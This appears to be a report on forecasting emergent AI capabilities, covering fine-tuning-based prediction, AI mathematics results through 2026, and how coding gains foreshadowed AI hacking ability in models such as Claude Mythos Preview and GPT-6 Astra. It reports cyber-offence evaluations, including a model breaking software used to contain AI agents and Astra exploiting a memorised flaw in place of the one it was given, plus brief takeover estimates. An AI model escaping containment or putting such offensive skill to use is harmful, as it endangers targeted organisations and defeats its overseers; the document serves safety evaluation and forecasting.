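Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that when they fine-tuned models on a task, performance began to rise earlier in pretraining, and that more fine-tuning examples moved this point earlier still. By varying the number of examples, they could work out where the point would be with almost none. This is the stage at which a future model should be able to do the task after seeing only a few examples in its prompt.

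They modelled the pretraining loss *E* at which the ability appears as

E = k (log D)^α + C

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, *α* and *C* are values that a computer fits to the results. They fitted the curve to copies of a model with 3 billion weights, saved at different stages of training, which were close to guessing on four tests. They then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. All four were close to the true point.

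By leaving out the more advanced copies, they measured how early they could have made a successful prediction. The last column below converts their results into time, on the assumption that developers use four times as much training computation each year:

| Test | Extra computation between prediction and ability | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
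| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months |

A year would be long enough to prepare some defences. But OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, which would give five years' notice on the same assumption. The smaller models already had those abilities to some degree. Forecasts are much better once scores have begun to rise, so testers gain a lot from making a dangerous task easy enough that current models occasionally succeed.

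Snell and colleagues also tried a harder test, the APPS programming problems, on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16%. The team predicted that the ability would appear in a Llama 2 model with about 325 billion weights, with a probable range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion.

They expect the method to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Testers who wanted to use it to test for hacking or weapons design abilities would also have to train a model on dangerous examples and keep that model secure.

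### What newer work has added

Later studies have made prediction look harder in general but possible in some narrow cases. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models grew, changed direction, varied too much to show a pattern or followed no trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that task scores remain difficult to predict even with carefully chosen measures, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is still contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

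The most precise recent forecasts come from looking inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed. Each eventually learned *induction*, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers already knew that induction depends on an attention head that attends to the previous token. The time this head formed predicted when induction would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the head typically formed about 15% of the training run before induction appeared.

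Howe then built an artificial language in which the same head was useful for another reason. In all ten runs where the model could not learn induction, the head formed anyway and gave a false alarm. A stricter rule that also required other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. Like chess ability, the head alone is a poor warning sign because it also appears in harmless systems. The approach also requires researchers to know how the ability works, and nobody has a comparable account of how a large model exploits a security flaw.

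Most of these forecasting studies follow an ability as pretraining proceeds or as models grow, but developers now get large gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Moonshot's jump in hacking skill came at that stage, and a forecast based on pretraining loss could have missed it. Some safety policies use the amount of training computation to decide when to retest a model, and they have the same weakness if they don't count the stages after pretraining.

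### Sudden usefulness: coding agents

Coding agents show how gradual progress can produce a rapid change in practice. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agents could write useful code but made compounding mistakes, so developers had to supervise them closely. By the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later, many developers were giving agents whole tasks. Opus 4.5 improved on earlier models but was not a new kind of system, and METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, had been rising for years.

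A simple calculation shows why the change in usefulness could be so quick. Suppose a programming task takes a developer two hours. Giving it to an agent takes half an hour, including writing the instructions and checking the result, and if the agent fails, the developer has to do the whole task anyway. The task has 50 steps, and the agent must get all of them right:

| Agent's accuracy on each step | Chance that it completes the task | Developer's average time |
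|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 141 minutes |
| 98% | 36% | 106 minutes |
| 99% | 61% | 77 minutes |
| 99.5% | 78% | 57 minutes |

When the agent gets 95% of steps right, it wastes the developer's time. At 98%, it saves a little time, and at 99.5%, it cuts the time by more than half. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than five percentage points over the whole range.

How reliable a model must be to help an attacker depends on the consequences of failure, which may vary greatly. A model that gets each of ten steps right 70% of the time completes the whole attack in only 3% of attempts. If the attacker can make 50 independent attempts, for example against 50 similar companies, the chance of at least one success is 76%. An attacker who has a single target and would lose access after one failed attempt needs a far more reliable model. A tester who reports only the 3% could therefore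 miss a danger that already exists for the 50 companies. Also reporting the success rate at each step and over many attempts would give some warning to both the companies and the single target.

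## What did AI's results in mathematics foretell?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI systems went from solving competition problems for schoolchildren to proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Several people had said in advance how likely such results were and what they would mean, so mathematics is a good field for checking a proposed warning sign against what followed.

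### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives top secondary-school students nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes proofs in a formal language, solved four. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five, just enough for a gold medal. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that its model followed the contest rules, without tools or internet access. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI had not built it with methods specific to the contest.

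In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a harder test called First Proof. Its ten questions came from their own research, and they kept their proofs secret for about a week so that no model could have seen them. OpenAI said that about five of an internal model's answers were probably right. Its staff had given the model limited help, such as suggesting that it retry a promising approach and choosing between its attempts. Google DeepMind's Aletheia system did about as well without help.

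The next result was on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve. Paul Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points, among *n* points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this *unit distance conjecture*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. A month before the announcement, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed it among the ten most important Erdős problems.

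In September, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

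The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

when mathematicians extend it to complex numbers *s*. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes below any large number stays very close to a standard estimate.

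In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas and did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to TLDR AI's *Muse Glimmer, OpenAI Cyber, Claude vs Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

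The full proof came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. A person contributed far more to this result than to most of the October ones. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts.

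Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof.

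The October manuscripts are therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone than the most famous result is, though a short prompt can also hide human work. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out that experts may still have chosen the problems, shaped the training and checked the answers.

### What forecasters had expected

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, looked for a question on which their views of AI progress gave different forecasts. They chose whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16% or more. Christiano put the chance of AI solving the hardest problem on the exam at only 4%.

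Christiano also wrote that a gold would raise his probability of *transformative AI* by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to far beyond human ability, would go from 30% to 50%. The first change moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2, and the second has a ratio of about 2.3. He therefore regarded a gold as a real but not overwhelming warning sign.

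Christiano expected that AI solving the hardest problems would reveal little about the nature of intelligence, or about whether trends in AI are reliable, because few people had worked on automated proof and there was hardly a trend to follow. But he thought it would give some support to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. If AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would revise his estimates in the same direction but by less.

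This last case happened in 2025, because both models failed on the sixth problem. Christiano confirmed that the gold counted. Since Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, anyone who had trusted the two equally could now give Yudkowsky's forecasts up to twice the weight of Christiano's. Christiano agreed that this would be too strong as a rule, since neither of them had thought carefully about the contest.

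Most other forecasters were further off. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about many future events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
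|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in general, including in reading and general knowledge, but the Mathematical Olympiad surprised them most. But those who foresaw this progress did not share a particular view of the danger. Across the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risks.

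The gold medal was also less informative when it came than the 2022 forecasts suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Anyone who had followed AI's mathematics scores every month had already seen most of the evidence, though someone who had last thought about the question in 2022 had good reason to be shocked.

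Few people expected research mathematics to follow so quickly. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked in a comment whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (reprinted in Willison, 2025). The proof came 16 months later. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams also reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

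Some forecasts were low partly because of how the questions were worded. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, the median answer was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. But the question required the Clay institute's approval, which cannot come until two years after publication. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland put the chance at only 2% by 2027, largely because of this rule, but at 40% by 2030. On Metaculus (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI to solve a Millennium problem alone, and they also had to allow time for peer review.

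### Did mathematics come first?

The order depends on which mathematical result one picks:

| Date | Mathematics | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold | |
| November 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.5, to which many developers gave whole programming tasks |
| February 2026 | About half of the First Proof questions | |
| April 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview, the model skilled at hacking |
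| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture | |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | |
| October 2026 | Progress on 372 problems | |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | GPT-6.2 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games |

The Olympiad gold came nine months before Mythos Preview, long enough for software companies to prepare. The unit distance result came a month after Mythos Preview, so anyone who waited for AI to solve a famous open problem before worrying about cyberattacks would have been too late.

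These dates are only weak evidence that the Olympiad gold foretold the gain in hacking. Programming improved over the same months, and it is much closer to hacking than geometry is. Also, OpenAI and Google won the golds, while Anthropic built Mythos Preview, so the table does not show one model gaining one skill and then the other.

In its August 2026 note, METR looked at whether the world as a whole was making discoveries faster, rather than picking out striking results. It treated January 2026 as a likely point for AI's effect to appear. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in the improvement of algorithms.

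The figures for security flaws are the most striking. They cover cURL, a tool for transferring data, the encryption library OpenSSL, the Firefox browser, and Microsoft's products. The fourth column assumes that the rest of 2026 continues at the same pace:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
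| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The last column is probably too low, because researchers do not always mention the tools they used. Many of the new flaws are minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Attackers had also not yet used most of the new flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. That gap may still close, since exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

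Discoveries in mathematics are harder to count. METR checked several lists of important problems that mathematicians had compiled before AI could solve any of them. In 2026, AI had helped settle two of these problems and half of a third, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample. The number of new combinatorics papers nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper contains a discovery. METR called the evidence of acceleration weak, but it wrote that before the autumn, while six of the seven Millennium problems were still open. The case for an acceleration in mathematics is now much stronger.

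METR tracked seven long-running measures of algorithmic progress, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard, and the best proven limit on how fast a computer can multiply very large matrices. None showed a clear change in pace. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time for training a network to recognise small images by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds, but human competitors had made improvements that large before.

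Mathematics led in contests, but hacking led in discoveries that mattered outside the laboratory, and public work on algorithms had not visibly sped up. METR suggests several reasons why the fields might differ. One is money, since Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. Another is that models may be better at some kinds of problem. METR may also have poorer data on some fields, or companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. Secrecy is most plausible for algorithms, because an AI company that finds a cheaper way to train models has a strong reason not to publish it. The public record is therefore weak evidence that AI companies are not making such discoveries.

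### Why mathematics might be a general sign

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that mathematics requires long reasoning in which a model notices and corrects its own mistakes. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. It will complete the proof without an error only about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If the model also notices and corrects 99% of its mistakes, only one step in 10,000 stays wrong, and the whole proof is right about 90% of the time.

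Many other long tasks, such as writing a large program or breaking into a network, also fail if one mistake goes unnoticed. Success at long proofs is good evidence that a model can do these tasks if its ability to catch its mistakes is general, but much weaker evidence if it has only learned what mistakes in mathematics look like. In small-scale training experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics improved coding and science but did little for logic puzzles, which suggests that the ability is partly general.

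Some people have made much stronger claims. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* suggests that once AI can beat people at mathematics, nothing else fundamental will remain. After the November proof, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the announcement to a private company saying it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

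The Riemann hypothesis had been a familiar example in discussions of AI risk for years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that is asked to prove it and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. His example was about a harmless-sounding goal pursued without limits, and it gave no reason to think that a system able to prove the hypothesis would be close to doing anything similar. Claude proved it on ordinary computers with a mathematician's guidance.

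Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

In 2024, models could barely solve any problems in a high-school mathematics contest, and two years later one had solved a Millennium problem. Patel thinks AI research will go the same way because it also rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, which models are already good at in mathematics. For example, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before they did.

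Patel even expects AI to be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a long list of proved conjectures has limited value to them. AI companies mostly want a model that works better, even if no one can explain why.

On this view, mathematics matters mainly as a preview of faster AI research. METR's August figures are some evidence against this view, since public work on algorithms had not sped up. Patel relies instead on signs of faster progress inside the companies. The fields also differ in practice, because a model can check thousands of possible proofs with little compute, but a company has to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works on one.

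Christiano has also become much more worried. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In 2022, he expected an Olympiad gold to raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 to only about 40%, so other developments must have changed his view far more than the gold did.

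### How the objections fared in autumn 2026

One objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof but not a business plan, so developers can reward correct proofs millions of times in training. Patel discussed this in an interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. They also discussed why real-world tasks fit poorly into reinforcement learning and how the value of a new concept may take a century to become clear. Williams similarly imagines a world in which AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

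This objection still applied after the autumn results, because they were all proofs or counterexamples. The results did show that a model can do mathematics without writing in a form a computer can check. The Xena Project, which promotes formal mathematics, reported that only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with computer-checkable code.

Even so, the objection is not very reassuring, because attackers can often check their results immediately too. If AI improves fastest where success is easy to verify, hacking should improve early, and METR's figures fit that. But ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the training contests METR followed can be judged by time alone, and progress in them had not sped up.

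Litt objected that AI's ability is uneven even within mathematics. In an interview with Epoch AI, he suggested that it could stay "jagged" for a long time. If a model can solve one hard problem and fail at another of similar difficulty, a famous success is weak evidence of its ability even in the rest of mathematics, and weaker evidence of its ability at hacking. In July 2025, he had also listed likely obstacles to AI doing research alone, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Olympiad contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years.

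The Riemann proof shows that AI can now contribute to work on this scale, at least with an expert's guidance, and the October results show that it often doesn't need that guidance. Litt's doubts about AI's ability to do serious research have therefore not held up well. In August 2026, he attended a workshop at OpenAI whose premise was that AI would become robustly superhuman at mathematics. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt describes a future in which mathematical progress stalls anyway, though he does not predict it.

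The point about unevenness has held up better. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about nine-tenths of the problems it received. People had not solved those problems either, so this does not show that the model was weaker than people. But it does mean that nobody could have confidently predicted from one success which other problems the model would solve.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised another objection in an essay that Patel quotes. He wrote that AI was beginning to automate proof, but that there was very little evidence that it could "ask powerful questions" or find new fields of study. Similarly, *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who thought that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, and that theorems alone are not enough.

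The autumn's results barely weakened this objection. Claude helped to answer a question that Riemann asked 167 years ago, and people also posed the Navier–Stokes problem and the unit distance conjecture. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. It may take years for people to understand the argument well enough to tell whether it also contains a deep new idea.

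The same is true of practical uses. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct applications for the October results but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some.

Whether AI can ask good questions may matter little for judging danger, though. Criminals who want to break into a bank already know what they want from the model. Patel similarly replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium problem without this ability, so it may be able to do much of AI research without it too. The objection matters more for systems that would have to choose their own research goals, the ability behind Etzioni's fourth canary.

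### A longer forecast from the same evidence

One can accept all of these results and still expect superintelligence to be a long way off. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel hosted a week after the Riemann proof, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that AI will far surpass human experts within about three years by rapidly improving itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation of human work is 2040.

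Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what would happen if AI took over AI research but had no more computing power or real-world data than before. Kokotajlo thinks better systems would probably find much better ways to use the same resources, and that those improvements would produce still better systems. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this loop would continue for long. If computing power or data limits progress, a large supply of excellent AI researchers would speed it up much less.

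The results in mathematics cannot settle this dispute, because checking a proof requires no new measurements of the world and no expensive training run. They do make it more likely that AI will soon be able to do the reasoning parts of AI research, but how much that speeds up the research overall depends on the other parts.

Despite his shorter forecast, Patel accepts some of the sceptics' case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current models still lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. Erdil does not find a 20% chance reassuring. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their estimates did not differ hugely and that either was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

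## Did gains in coding warn of gains in hacking?

Programming is closer than mathematics to a dangerous skill, hacking, because programmers and hackers both work on code. Anyone who followed coding scores in 2025 could have predicted that AI systems would get better at hacking, and roughly how fast. It was much harder to predict when one would first turn flaws in well-protected software into working attacks, because that ability went from very rare to common in about two months.

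### What the two skills share

A programmer fixing a fault in unfamiliar software reads the code, guesses the cause, runs the program to test the guess, and tries again if it was wrong. Carlini and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview searching for security flaws in nearly the same way. They ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, with a short prompt asking it to find a flaw in a program. The model read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws, and finished with either a report or a statement that it had found nothing.

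Coding and hacking can both take many hours, so an agent has to keep track of what it has tried and recover from its mistakes. Both also give quick feedback. A programmer's tests pass or fail, and for one important class of security flaws, a checking tool shows whether a suspected flaw is real. All 112 flaws that Anthropic reported in the Firefox browser using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were genuine.

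Hacking also needs skills that ordinary programming doesn't use, such as avoiding detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 85% to 100% on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws and from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. Evasion improved the least despite having the most room for improvement, though the three categories together contained only 22 tasks.

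Better coding tools can also give hacking ability to people who lack it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study of *capture-the-flag* challenges, exercises in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text. Even with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, novices and technical users found the harder challenges very difficult. RAND now finds that people with no security expertise can solve all of them with a coding agent such as Claude Code.

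### Which scores rose first?

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested AI systems' hacking skills since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put average success on apprentice-level tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

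These percentages cannot show whether coding improved first, because a coding test and a hacking test may differ in difficulty. METR's time horizon puts both on a scale of human working hours. If the horizons in software (*S*) and hacking (*H*) both double every *T* months, hacking will reach the present level of software after

lead = T × log₂(S / H)

Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks. The best models of July 2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes, and it was doubling about every 5 months. In 2026, Lyptus Research ran a similar study with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives its result as about three hours for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Combining these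 figures with METR's gives two very different leads:

| | Software horizon | Hacking horizon | Lead of software over hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of 2025 | 50 to 200 minutes (software and similar fields) | 6 minutes | 15 to 25 months |
| Models of late 2025 and early 2026 | 4 hours 49 minutes (Opus 4.5) | About 3 hours (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) | About 4 months |

Coding's lead over hacking seems to have collapsed within a year, but much of the change probably comes from how the horizons were measured. At Peters's doubling time, a 6-minute horizon in July 2025 would have grown to about 16 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, but Lyptus measured roughly 180 minutes. Peters had based many of the human times on one set of contest tasks, and later agreed with a reader that those times were hard to compare with others. This could explain much of the gap between hacking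 and coding.

The four-month figure is unreliable too, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain. The hacking result comes from newer models, whose software horizons were probably longer, so the true lead may have been greater. Coding was probably ahead, but these studies cannot show whether its lead was a few months or more than a year.

The rates of progress are easier to compare. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the hacking horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. This uses a stricter standard of 80% success, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. By the same standard, the institute calculated from METR's data that software horizons had doubled every 4.2 months. Leaving out any single model moves the hacking figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so there is no clear difference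 between the two rates.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon for hacking was doubling every 8 months. A forecaster who relied on that estimate would have expected the horizon to grow almost threefold in a year, but at the rate the institute found three months later, it would grow almost sixfold. A forecaster who ignored the hacking results and assumed that hacking would keep pace with software would have predicted about sevenfold growth, which is much closer. The institute calculated the software rate afterwards, so this comparison benefits from hindsight. It still supports using coding as a warning sign, because researchers had more data on coding and could see its trend more clearly.

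Coding agents also became useful before AI hacking became alarming, since Anthropic released Opus 4.5 less than five months before it announced Mythos Preview.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A month before that announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was good at both. The table combines results from Carlini and colleagues and the AI Security Institute, whose test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours:

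| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious crashes found in open-source programs | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Programs it took over completely | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The measures of partial progress rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, while complete successes went from none or almost none to many. This is the pattern to expect when every step of a task has to succeed. Testers who looked only at finished attacks would have had almost no warning from Opus 4.6, even though it could already find flaws and get halfway through a network attack. Partial progress was the better warning sign, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after releasing Opus 4.6.

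Outsiders cannot directly check Anthropic's explanation that general improvements produced the hacking skill, and a model can learn about security from its general training data without being deliberately taught it. But other evidence is consistent with the explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its gain in hacking after Moonshot removed security material from its later training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview also improved in many other fields. The AI Security Institute found that including Mythos Preview in METR's software trend shortened the doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months, so it was ahead of the trend in software as well as hacking.

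SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, may be less useful as a warning in future. Verdent's *Claude Mythos Preview* gives the model's score as 93.9%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend in hacking depends on which part of hacking one measures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined many hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploiting flaws. It found the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

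Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traces part of this disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the first tests used to compare the models were also too easy to show a difference. When the AI Security Institute tested a newer version on a simulated network called The Last Ones, it completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

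The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, April disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level, and May disclosures were 262% above it. But these partners had just received credits from Anthropic for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but the model found no new kinds of flaw. In cURL, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

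So the break was mainly in exploitation. The AI Security Institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked a faster trend or a single jump. Its tests had become too easy to settle the question, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Epoch AI reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, improved only modestly on its hacking benchmarks.

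### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels for hacking, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" (hardened systems have extra protection against attack). It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

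On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. Tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity". OpenAI reported both advances together, so Astra's coding results gave little or no warning of its hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first model at that level.

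Part of the evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the program that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be too high, because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

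Other tests also showed a large gain over Sol, including two by Irregular:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a program does without its source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software like that used to contain AI agents | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and devices (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Many-stage attacks, average success (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |

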